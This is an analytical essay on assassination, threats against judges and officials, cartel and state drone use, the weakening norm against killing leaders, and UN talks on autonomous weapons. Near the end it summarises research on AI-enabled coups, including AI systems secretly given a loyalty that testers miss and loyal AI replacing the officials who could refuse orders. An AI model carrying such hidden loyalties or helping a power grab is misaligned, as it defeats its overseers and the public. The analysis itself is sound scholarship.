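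Less senior figures protect themselves by giving up some contact with the public. After an attacker murdered David Amess at an open meeting with constituents in 2021, some British members of parliament began to see people only by appointment. Iran International, a Persian-language television channel critical of Tehran, closed its London studios in February 2023 on police advice and broadcast from Washington until it reopened in London that September. American judges have made smaller changes. According to CREW, Justice Amy Coney Barrett told Congress that she had to explain to her son why she owns a bulletproof vest.

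Some people leave public life. Markus Nierth, the volunteer mayor of the German village of Tröglitz, resigned in 2015 when far-right demonstrators planned to march to his house. Sigrid Kaag, then the Dutch finance minister, announced in 2023 she would leave national politics because of the effect of threats on her family. In early 2024 Mike Freer, a British justice minister, said he would not stand for parliament again after threats and an arson attack on his office.

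The Federal Bar Association warns that a lack of security could drive judges from the bench and put off good candidates, but it gives no numbers. Resignations are visible, while nobody records the people who decide against standing for a town council because they fear for their children. They probably outnumber those who resign, and more guards for ministers would not help them.

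## What killing leaders does to governments

Assassins tend to strike during wars, coups and disputed elections, so a country whose leader is assassinated was often already in trouble. Comparing it with a peaceful country would make those earlier problems look like effects of the killing. Jones and Olken avoid this error by comparing successful assassinations with failed attempts.

The method compares countries where an assassination attempt killed the leader with countries where the leader survived, and it relies on luck having separated the two. In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near the spot where he had been speaking. In 1963 a rifleman killed John F. Kennedy in a moving car. A few minutes or inches would have reversed either result, and neither had much to do with the condition of Germany or the United States. If chance largely decided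 which attempts killed the leader, the two groups of countries should have been alike beforehand, and the leader's death should explain any later difference.

Whether an attempt killed the leader did not depend only on chance, because guns kill far more often than bombs and attackers may prefer guns in some kinds of country. Jones and Olken therefore adjusted for the weapon and checked that countries whose leaders died and those whose leaders survived looked broadly similar before the attempts.

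| What they measured | After a killing, compared with a failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Autocracy moves towards democracy in the following year | 13 percentage points more likely |
| Later leaders of an autocracy change under the country's own rules, not by force | 19 percentage points more likely |
| Institutions of a democracy | No detectable change |
| Small conflict already under way | Gets worse |
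| Large war already under way | Weaker signs that it ends sooner |

NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of the study, reports the difference for autocracies, which Jones and Olken found lasted at least ten years. The difference may arise because power in an autocracy depends heavily on one person, whereas a democracy has a successor and an election date ready. Lyndon Johnson, for example, took the presidential oath about two hours after Kennedy was shot.

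The estimate rests on few events. Even if all 59 leaders who died in the study's attacks had been autocrats, 13 percentage points would amount to fewer than eight countries, so different outcomes in three or four countries would change the result a good deal. The estimate is also an average, and individual cases can differ greatly from it. Within hours of the killing of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, in April 1994, a genocide began that killed at least half a million people.

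An assassination may also change a country's policies without changing its institutions. In 1995 an Israeli opposed to the peace process with the Palestinians murdered the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin. Israel remained a democracy, but six months later Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the peace process, narrowly won the election. Historians still argue about whether Rabin would have won it and saved the process. A measure of institutions would not capture any effect on the peace process, which was what the assassin cared about.

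The results also don't cover judges, mayors or legislators, who probably have more to fear from cheap drones than presidents do. Perliger studied a wider range of victims. He found that protests against the government often followed the killing of legislators, and that unrest and violence tended to rise after opposition leaders were killed. He also found that countries usually became less democratic after a head of state was killed, which contradicts Jones and Olken. But he studied only lethal attacks and so could not compare them with failed attempts, and some of the decline in democracy may have begun before the killing.

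### If more attempts succeeded

The 13-point figure is the gap between a killing and a failed attempt. It does not show whether an attempt, on average, makes democracy more or less likely, because most attempts fail and failure may have its own effects. Jones and Olken tried to measure the effects of failure by matching countries that had a failed attempt with similar countries that had none. Failed attempts seemed to make democratic change slightly less likely, perhaps because a dictator who survives cracks down. This estimate is weaker than the main one because chance does not determine which countries have an attempt.

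The average effect of an attempt on an autocrat can be written as

average effect = effect of a failure + 13 points × success rate

At the historical success rate of about 25 per cent, the second term is 3.25 points. At 50 per cent it would be 6.5 points, so doubling the success rate would add 3.25 points to the average, regardless of the effect of a failed attempt. Whether the average is above zero depends on that effect, for which the table uses three invented values.

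| Success rate | Failure has no effect | Failure costs 1 point | Failure costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.3 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 25% | +3.25 | +2.25 | +0.25 |
| 50% | +6.5 | +5.5 | +3.5 |

In the last column, the average attempt has almost no effect at the historical success rate, because three failures roughly cancel out one killing. The top row matters if cheap drones mainly attract beginners. Suppose attempts on autocrats rose from 100 to 300 while the success rate fell to 10 per cent. Killings would rise from 25 to 30, but if each failure lowers the chance of a move towards democracy by 3 points, the 300 attempts would lead to about five fewer such moves than no attempts at all.

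All of this assumes that the 13 points would stay the same, which is doubtful if attacks became much more common. The figure comes from a period with about two recorded attempts on national leaders a year. New attackers might choose different countries and victims. A second killing in the same country might also have a very different effect from the first, since a public that has just lost two presidents may want order more than elections.

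The method also compares only countries that had an attack, so it cannot detect how leaders everywhere would behave if they all felt less safe. At a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, a leader who stays in office for ten years has about a 3 per cent chance of being assassinated. At ten times that yearly risk, the chance would be 26 per cent. Autocrats facing those odds would probably spend more on secret police and trust fewer people, and some decent candidates would not run for office. Those changes would affect countries that never had an attempt, and they could easily outweigh the effect of the killings.

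### Unrest and the rules of succession

How much disorder follows a killing seems to depend on whether people agree about who takes over. *The Political Consequences of Assassination* (Iqbal and Zorn, 2008) examined every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997 for effects on unrest, instability and civil war. It found the largest effects on instability where succession was informal and unregulated.

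Haiti had no functioning parliament when gunmen killed President Jovenel Moïse in 2021, and its top judge had recently died. Two men claimed to be the lawful prime minister, and the Senate's remaining members backed a third man for president. Armed gangs, already strong, later took over most of the capital.

Iqbal and Zorn's result is compatible with Jones and Olken's. When one man holds all the power and has no agreed successor, his death may lead to elections in one country and civil war in another, so democracy and disorder could both increase on average. But Iqbal and Zorn's sample contains at most a few dozen killings, and countries with no rules for succession tend to be unstable for other reasons too.

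A government that worries about assassination can, at little expense, publish a clear order of succession and keep the people in it from all gathering in one place. These measures protect the state even if the leader is killed, and they reduce what an attacker can hope to gain.

### Removing the heads of armed groups

Governments have killed or captured the heads of armed groups much more often than they have killed one another's presidents, so there is more evidence about the effects of removing such leaders, but it is divided. Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, found that removing a leader is less likely to break large, old and well-organised groups than small, young ones, according to African Eye Report's *The War in Iran*. But the political scientist Patrick Johnston, who applied the comparison of successful and failed attempts to wars against insurgents, found that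 campaigns in which the government killed or captured a leader were more likely to end quickly and in the government's favour than campaigns in which it tried and failed.

Jordan asks whether the group collapses, while Johnston asks whether the war goes better for the government. The answers can differ because a group can survive the loss of its leader and still lose ground.

Mexico has twice made a policy of targeting cartel leaders. Under President Felipe Calderón, from 2006 to 2012, the security forces killed or arrested many cartel bosses in what was known as the kingpin strategy. The cartels split into smaller factions that fought over territory, and murders rose sharply. Since October 2024, President Claudia Sheinbaum's government has again gone after leaders, along with middlemen and financiers. It inherited a cartel war that began after American authorities arrested Ismael Zambada,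 a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, in July 2024. ACLED, which counts violent incidents worldwide, largely from press reports, recorded 116 incidents involving armed groups in Sinaloa in the quarter of his arrest and 330 in the next.

The killing of Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, turned out differently, at least in the first six months. He led the Jalisco cartel until federal forces raided his hideout on 22 February 2026. The table gives ACLED's figures for violence involving armed groups, excluding their clashes with the security forces.

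| Place | Change in violent incidents, January to August 2026 compared with the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mexico as a whole | −19% |
| Jalisco | −41% |
| Sinaloa | −29% |
| Michoacán | −15% |
| Morelos | +78% |

The fall in violence in Jalisco is hard to attribute to the raid, because violence there had already dropped by 21 per cent in 2025. The cartel has no serious rival in its home state, so it can lie low while soldiers are there. It may also be hiding its killings, since Jalisco's capital has had the most forced disappearances in the country. In Sinaloa and Michoacán, violence fell overall but moved to new municipalities. In Morelos it rose after the police arrested several local extortion bosses, probably because rivals competed for their business. Nobody has yet shown that the operations caused any of these changes, and six months is a short time to judge whether the Jalisco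 cartel will split.

The Jalisco and Sinaloa cases resemble the findings about states. The Jalisco cartel, a cohesive organisation with no strong challenger, has so far replaced its leader, while the Sinaloa cartel's rival factions went to war with each other. A town whose mayor is the only person willing to stand up to a cartel may therefore be more vulnerable to losing its leader than the cartel is.

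### The norm against killing foreign leaders

States have long tended not to kill each other's leaders, even in war. Thomas (2000), in *Norms and Security*, traces this norm from Roman times and explains it partly by self-interest. Weak states and rebels could assassinate a leader without an army. Great powers had the strongest armies, so they gained from a rule that treated open war as legitimate and assassination as dishonourable. Thomas thought the norm might be declining as terrorism and guerrilla warfare spread.

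Governments have sometimes refused to kill enemy leaders and sometimes tried to. In 1939 the British military attaché in Berlin offered to have Hitler shot. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, refused to use "assassination as a substitute for diplomacy", according to Articles of War's *State Practice in Assassination* (2024). Three years later, Czech agents trained in Britain killed the SS general Reinhard Heydrich, and the Germans murdered thousands of Czechs in revenge. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush rejected a proposal to kill Saddam Hussein. His son's government opened the 2003 invasion of Iraq by trying to kill Saddam from the air.

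The law against killing leaders is narrower than the norm against it. A 1973 United Nations convention requires its members to make the murder of "internationally protected persons" a crime and to prosecute or extradite suspects. It protects diplomats and some other officials, but heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers only while they are abroad, so it does not apply to a president killed at home. The United States also forbids its employees to take part in assassination, but the ban is an executive order from the 1970s, which a president can override at any time (Washington Monthly, 2026).

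The killing of Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 started a dispute over the meaning of the norm against assassination. In Verfassungsblog, Duroy and Trenta called it a new stage in the norm's erosion and the first time that either the United States or Israel had directly killed a sitting head of state. They assumed that no armed conflict was under way, in which case the killing would almost certainly be illegal. A reply on the same site, *Killing Khamenei* (2026), shared their worry about the precedent but challenged that assumption. If Israel and Iran were already at war, the law of war applied, and it allows attacks on enemy military commanders. *Does International Law Prohibit the Assassination of State Leaders?* (2026), also in Verfassungsblog, goes further and argues that no general rule forbids killing state leaders, although particular rules protect them in some circumstances. Just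 Security's *Khamenei's Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* treats the strikes as both an act of aggression and a breach of the norm.

Most of these writers could be right at once, because a custom can restrain governments without being law and can weaken while the law stays the same. Großklaus doubts that "erosion" is the best description. He argues that the rule against assassination draws on two older ideas, state sovereignty and liberal values, and that governments that want to kill someone appeal to one against the other. A government that calls its target a tyrant or terrorist invokes liberal values to override state sovereignty.

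### Iran after Khamenei

Khamenei died in the first hour of the war, in a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). Duroy and Trenta describe a joint operation, but Usher (2026) writes in *Killing Khamenei* that Israel carried out the strike and the United States supplied his location. Within hours, Israel's defence minister authorised the army to kill other senior Iranian officials, and later strikes killed many of them.

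Iran's government did not collapse. An interim council took over, and within about a week the country had named Khamenei's son Mojtaba supreme leader. President Trump claimed in March that the campaign had achieved "regime change", but Iran replaced its dead commanders and kept fighting. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026) concludes that the attempt at regime change failed, but notes that killing commanders to disrupt an army is a separate aim with its own rationale.

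Iran was unusually well prepared for its leader's death. Khamenei was 86, and according to the Institute for European Policymaking's *Decapitation Without Collapse*, officials had been planning for a transition since the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Several councils and security services share power in Iran, so others had the authority to act when he died. This is consistent with Iqbal and Zorn's findings about states with formal rules for succession.

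There is more evidence of hardening in Iran. In *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* (March 2026), Vatanka judged that the Revolutionary Guards' growing hold on power mattered more than the succession. In August, Mojtaba Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards in the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council's work. Reuters' *Factbox-Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026) describes him as a prominent hardliner and a close ally of the new leader. In the opinion article *Tehran Games* (2026), Azizi, an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, sees the appointment as part of a wider rise of hardliners.

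Iran retaliated at once, attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf and Jordan. A deal to halt the fighting followed in June, but it did not settle the conflict. At the end of November Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and Rezaei was threatening to attack American bases in Europe and data centres in the Gulf if the war resumed. Iran has also reportedly plotted against American officials, which, if true, would be a further form of retaliation.

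The killing did damage the office of supreme leader. Mojtaba Khamenei was wounded in the strike, and by early December he had not appeared in public or made a broadcast. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he sent no message to his father's main funeral ceremonies in July. By late August they were describing "a vacuum at the heart of his country's leadership" in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (2026). A leader who stays out of sight may be safer, but he is less able to settle quarrels between his subordinates or persuade the public to accept a compromise.

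Iran alone cannot refute Jones and Olken's average finding. Their results imply that most autocracies stay autocratic after an assassination, and they provide little evidence about a leader killed on the first day of a large foreign bombing campaign. The effects of Khamenei's death cannot be separated from those of the war. He was also 86, so the killing brought forward a succession that was probably only a few years away. Iran is better evidence against the belief that a government with deep institutions will fall if its leader is killed.

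### Cheap weapons and the norm

Thomas's explanation implies that if a poor state or a rebel group could kill a president with a small, cheap drone, great powers would have more reason to defend a rule against assassination, and the poor state would have more reason to break it. The argument that the rule will erode is that it cannot last long when strong states want it only for others. After Hardeep Singh Nijjar's killing in Canada, a former American intelligence official imagined India's prime minister looking at other countries' targeted killings and asking, "Why not us?"

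Deniability would further weaken the custom against killing leaders. States follow many customs because they expect to be punished for violating them, and nobody can punish an unknown attacker. A government could also blame a rival for a killing by a domestic opponent, or be blamed for a killing it had no part in. Khamenei's killing offers little guidance on deniability, because Israel announced it. Four days later, Israel's defence minister threatened to kill Khamenei's successor too (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

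The opposite argument is that mutual vulnerability could deter assassination. Leaders who order assassinations are usually much safer than their targets. If they lost that advantage, they might decide that the best way to stay alive was to leave foreign leaders alone. British and American secret services seldom murdered anyone in the Second World War, partly because they saw assassination as "a dangerous game to start", in the words of the historian Max Hastings.

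Fear of retaliation can deter leaders from ordering assassinations only if the victim's side can identify the culprit and strike back. Cheap drones would make it easier to strike back but harder to identify the culprit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader who orders a killing is certain to be identified and then has a 2 per cent chance of being killed in revenge. If drones tripled the chance that revenge succeeds but only one culprit in three were identified, the risk would still be 2 per cent. Leaders' greater vulnerability would strengthen the norm against assassination only if investigators could still trace the weapons, so better attribution may do more for the norm than another declaration supporting it.

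Russia and Ukraine provide a partial test of whether mutual vulnerability leads to restraint, since each can reach the other's territory with agents and drones. Each has still targeted the other's officers, and Russian forces reportedly tried to kill President Volodymyr Zelensky at the start of the invasion in 2022. But leaders may fear much less for their generals than for themselves. Iran could not threaten Israeli or American leaders nearly as much as Israel and the United States could threaten Iran's, so the war of 2026 shows how states behave when vulnerability is one-sided. There has not yet been a conflict in which both leaders believed that a cheap weapon could reach them, and the argument for restraint depends on how they would react.

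## Threats of killing as a means of control

Fear of being killed can change politics even if nobody dies. If a mayor drops an investigation after a cartel's threat, the cartel gets what it wanted without having to deal with an unknown successor.

Coercion means getting people to do something, or to refrain from it, by threatening to hurt them. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from brute force, which in Small Wars Journal's summary succeeds by taking, destroying or physically denying what an adversary values. Killing a judge to get them off a case is brute force, while frightening the judge into dismissing it is coercion. Coercion works only if the judge decides to give in, which requires them to believe the threat, know what the threatener wants, and expect to be safe after complying.

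These conditions fit into a rough formula. A person who weighed only the dangers would give in when

cost of giving in < (chance of attack after refusing − chance of attack after giving in) × harm of an attack

Suppose that giving in would do someone 20 units of harm, through shame or damage to their career, and an attack would do 1,000. All figures here are invented.

| Invented case | Chance of attack after refusing | Chance of attack after giving in | Pressure to give in | Result |
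|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary threat | 2% | 1% | 10 | Refuses |
| The threatener gets a better weapon | 4% | 1% | 30 | Gives in |
| Everyone hostile gets a better weapon | 4% | 3% | 10 | Refuses |

In the last row, the person is in far more danger than at the start but has no more reason to obey. This could easily happen to a judge, because a ruling either way makes somebody angry.

### Drones and the conditions of coercion

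Cheap drones mainly make threats easier to believe. Many threats are hard to believe because anyone who carried them out would probably be imprisoned or killed, and a remote weapon reduces that risk. Guards are also less reassuring to someone who fears an attack from the air. But no small-drone attack on a chosen public figure has clearly succeeded so far, so a threat of one still lacks a frightening precedent.

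Drones don't help a threatener explain what he wants, and they may make it harder for his target to believe that complying will bring safety. In *Can Drones Coerce?*, Grieco and Hutto (2026) find that American drone strikes weakened terrorist groups and did them heavy damage, but that drones made it harder to send clear threats and to assure anyone of restraint. They conclude that armed drones are poor instruments of coercion in counterterrorism. Coercion is difficult in that setting because a militant whom the United States wants dead has little reason to think that better behaviour will save him. A cartel that only wants a mayor to look away can make a more believable promise to spare him.

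Anonymity protects the attacker but makes it harder to coerce anyone. If nobody knows who sent a drone, nobody knows which policy to change or whom to satisfy. An anonymous sender also has no reputation to lose by breaking a promise. Organisations can partly avoid these problems by using a collective name while their members stay hidden. In the 1980s Colombian drug traffickers calling themselves "the Extraditables" demanded an end to extradition to the United States. Traffickers had the justice minister Rodrigo Lara Bonilla murdered in 1984 and the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán in 1989. In June 1991 an assembly writing a new constitution voted to ban the extradition of Colombians, and the trafficker Pablo Escobar surrendered the same day. Bribes and genuine public opposition to extradition also influenced the vote, and Colombia lifted the ban in 1997. Still, the campaign met all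 three conditions using guns and car bombs.

States can also coerce each other without making explicit demands. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes deniable attacks that signal to another government that it should quietly change its behaviour, such as Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic. Because the attacker demands nothing openly, the victim can comply without publicly giving in. This works only if the victim can guess who is responsible and what they want, so the attacks can be only thinly deniable. *Europe's Strategic Trap* (2026), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, argues that Russian assassinations, sabotage and drone incursions in Europe since 2022 form one such campaign, aimed at European support for Ukraine, and that it is effective. European governments were still paying for much of Ukraine's defence when the report was published, so any success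 must be in help they reduced, delayed or never offered, which is difficult to measure.

Any kind of coercion is hard to study when its victims comply quietly. A prosecutor who never opens a case leaves no record of the decision, and nobody else may know that a threat influenced it.

### What American judges told interviewers

Two studies published on 31 August 2026 tried to get round this by asking the people under threat. *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026), from New York University's Rule of Law Lab, draws on interviews by researchers at NYU and the University of California, Berkeley, with 34 federal judges appointed by presidents of both parties. The interviews took place between October 2025 and July 2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Lawyers and bar associations should defend judicial independence, new report says* (2026). *Protecting Judges from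 Rising Threats* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at NYU's law school, draws on conversations with 35 sitting and retired federal judges.

A judge in the NYU and Berkeley group considered ruling differently to protect their family, struggled with the fear for almost an hour, and then ruled as the law required, according to So (2026), *Studies reveal that US judge pondered changing ruling in response to threats*. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that nearly every sitting judge the Brennan Center interviewed said threats had not swayed their rulings. Many doubted that this would last if the pressure kept growing.

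The threats had clearer effects on judges' lives than on their rulings. After ruling against the Trump administration on immigration enforcement, one district judge received more than 700 threatening phone calls. Somebody had posted the floor plan of the judge's home online, and the judge paid for a safe room. Other judges restricted their children's routines, and some had considered leaving the bench. The phone calls to the district judge could not change the ruling that provoked them, but they could influence that judge's next ruling, or the next ruling of a colleague who heard about them.

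The interviews can't establish how often coercion works. Threatened judges may have been readier than others to talk, which would exaggerate the problem. Judges who had given in would be the least likely to volunteer, or to admit it even anonymously, which would hide it. The samples also overlap, since Judge Esther Salas contributed to both studies. Even if 34 judges were chosen at random, answered truthfully and had never given in, the true share of all judges who had could still be as high as 8 per cent.

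Researchers could run a better test because federal courts assign most cases to judges at random. They could compare how judges ruled in similar cases before and after a serious threat, with unthreatened judges as a comparison group. This would require detailed records of threats. NYU's Rule of Law Lab recommends that the agencies responsible for judicial security collect and publish reliable data. It also finds that prosecutors rarely bring charges over threats to judges.

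None of the reported threats seems to have involved a drone. The anonymous pizza deliveries frightened judges using only an address and, in many cases, the name of Judge Salas's murdered son. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, took the message to be "we know where you live, we know where your children live", according to News From The States, an American news site. One gunman's attack in 2020 gave strangers a way to frighten many other judges years later. A well-publicised killing by drone could likewise help people who have never owned a drone to frighten others. Police would then have to deal with more frightening threats, most of them empty.

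Lasnik opted out of cases involving the Trump administration so he could speak freely about attacks on the rule of law. His choice was voluntary and defiant, but it still removed an experienced judge from those cases.

### Cartel drones and control of territory

*Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes Håvard Haugstvedt's study of 44 documented drone incidents involving Latin American cartels between 2017 and 2024. The Jalisco cartel was responsible for 18 and La Familia Michoacana for 14, together nearly three-quarters of the total. Most took place in the Mexican states of Michoacán and Guerrero, where cartels fight over drug production and smuggling routes.

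Most armed groups with drones overwhelmingly attack soldiers and police, but Haugstvedt found that the cartels hit civilians and private property far more often, which he interprets as deliberate. In his account, attacks on farming communities weaken support for rival groups and remind whole towns who controls the area, and the videos cartels circulate matter almost as much as the explosives.

The sample is small compared with the roughly 600 attacks that Mexico's defence ministry recorded between 2020 and mid-2023. Researchers probably hear only about attacks that made the news or that a cartel filmed, which would make drone attacks look more like public messages than they usually are. Haugstvedt also has to infer the cartels' motives from their targets. A cartel may bomb a village because its drones are inaccurate and villages are easy to hit, or because it wants the land empty, which is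 closer to brute force than to coercion. To show coercion, a study would need to track what the villagers and local officials did afterwards.

Some incidents are easier to interpret. In one involving a cartel drone, described by the American defence website War on the Rocks, a man found a note telling him to stop interfering with the local cartel's business. HCSS's *Looming & Lethal* (2024), on drone use by Mexican crime groups, lists coercing people who resist the groups as one of three main uses, along with smuggling and watching rivals' territory.

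The Russian drone campaign in Kherson meets the conditions of coercion more fully. Its videos and warnings made the threat believable, residents understood they were supposed to leave, and those who went far enough escaped the drones. Thousands left, although shelling and the loss of shops and buses also drove them out.

The cartels and the Russian pilots did not need to identify anyone, because someone who wants to control a place can threaten whoever is in it. Existing drones are good enough for that. Soldiers react much as civilians do. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* judges that merely knowing an armed group has weaponised drones is probably already changing how Colombia plans operations against the National Liberation Army, a rebel group, because units will be unwilling to move without protection against drones.

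### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

A government can publish its demands as laws and can usually spare people who obey, so it meets two of the conditions more easily than a cartel does. But it cannot carry out its threats if enough of its police and soldiers refuse to shoot.

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist, argued in *On Violence* (1970) that even the most brutal ruler needs helpers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the point to autonomous weapons, warning that a dictator could use them without fearing that his troops would turn against him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, extends the argument from soldiers to the whole state. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as officers, officials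 and engineers, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could do their work, a few people could seize power without them.

The three researchers describe three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could secretly give a system a loyalty that testers miss. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at things like strategy and hacking. The researchers add that a plotter would not need to replace an entire army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

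Historical evidence suggests that refusal by soldiers and officials matters. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute part of the difference to soldiers and officials being more likely to change sides when the protesters are unarmed.

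However, when soldiers refuse orders or desert, a ruler can often replace them or rely on others. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other units killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Many Syrian soldiers deserted after 2011, but loyal units and foreign allies kept Bashar al-Assad in power for another thirteen years.

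This suggests that machines would matter more for suppressing crowds than for killing individuals. A government needs only a few willing people to kill one exile, and governments have rarely had trouble finding them. But it may need 10,000 people to obey at the same time to hold a capital against hundreds of thousands of protesters. If one person could operate twenty armed drones, 500 people would be enough, and it is much easier to pick 500 loyalists than 10,000. A weapon used against a crowd needs only to detect human beings, which software can already do, and a ruler may not care much whom it hits. The difficulty of identifying one individual, which limits a lone assassin, therefore offers little protection to a crowd.

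One objection is that drones need people to repair, charge and supply them, and those people can refuse too, though they may find it easier to go along with the killing because they are farther from it. Police also do much that a drone can't, such as questioning suspects or recruiting informers. A ruler who depends on software is vulnerable to whoever maintains it, much as Roman emperors were vulnerable to their own guards. Rulers who already have reliable elite units may gain little from drones.

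A more general objection is that security forces may be slow to adopt the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology, however quickly it improves. If security forces were that slow, courts and legislatures would have time to respond. But their analysis expressly excludes military AI, and Ukraine's army adopted small drones within about three years. An army at war has stronger reasons to hurry than a peacetime police force, so neither the paper nor Ukraine's experience settles how fast a frightened ruler would adopt the technology.

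Some of the practices in this argument already exist. Police in China's Xinjiang region have used a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to flag people for investigation, as Human Rights Watch reported in 2019. Officers still made the visits and arrests. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving each one. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target. Some governments also use agents to kill critics abroad, and some, including Ethiopia's, use remotely piloted armed drones against rebels at home.

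There appears to be no public record of a government using autonomous weapons against its own protesters or dissidents. Predictions that loyal machines will replace soldiers and officials have not yet come true. But surveillance is already reducing the number of willing people a ruler needs, because a small force that knows where everyone is can do the work of a much larger one.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

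States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group finished three years of work with a report adopted on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for the members to order negotiations on a binding agreement at their conference in Geneva that November.

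Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed this, and most of the members supported them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on the last night the text still called for the members to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both ideas. By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives the same outcome. The members have until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord and made no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged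 that the secretary-general had hoped for more.

Campaigners may now look for another forum. In 1997 a group of states agreed a ban on landmines outside the convention, without Russia, China or the United States. Most countries joined, and production and trade fell sharply. But ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that several European countries have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably face the same strain, and it would be more difficult because much of what it banned would be software.

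Even a strong agreement in Geneva might do little to protect a judge or a protester, because the convention covers wars, including civil wars, but excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A new protocol could have a wider scope, but governments that resist limits on their armies seem unlikely to accept them for their police.

Assassins would ignore a treaty, but supporters of a ban can answer that it would limit the supply of weapons, as the ban on chemical weapons does, because armed groups often use what armies have developed. This argument would have been stronger before governments bought small drones by the million. It still has some force for software that recognises individuals, if states have not yet put it into mass production.

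### Human approval and developers' rules

Many governments say that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about what that requires. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves every strike. The draft text in Geneva similarly proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Ukraine's stricter rule against autonomous targeting in the final stage is under pressure from drone makers, who point out that jamming can cut the link needed for human approval.

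A requirement for human approval can also become a formality. If officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds on each name, as +972 reported, one officer could approve about 1,400 in an eight-hour shift. One willing officer would then satisfy the rule while replacing many people who might have refused. To preserve the check on rulers, a law would have to limit how many strikes one person may approve, or require several people to agree. Such a law would not restrain a murderer, who would approve the attack personally.

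The companies that make AI systems can also restrict how customers use them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers forbid their systems to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving a few people sole access to the most powerful ones. Unlike a treaty, these rules don't require rival states to agree. But a company can drop them, as Google did in February 2025 with its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

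Governments can also pressure companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Some people object in principle to private companies deciding what an elected government may do with its weapons. Another worry is that a company able to refuse a government could also use its systems to serve its own leaders, a danger Davidson and colleagues describe.

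AI companies' usage rules have little effect on the drones. The software that detects and follows a target is small enough to run on a cheap onboard computer without an internet connection, and the basic methods are public, so a company like Anthropic cannot stop its use by suspending an account. The rules could matter more to a ruler who wanted AI to sort through millions of intercepted messages or replace reluctant officials, because that work needs far more capable systems. But the ruler could instead use models that anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.
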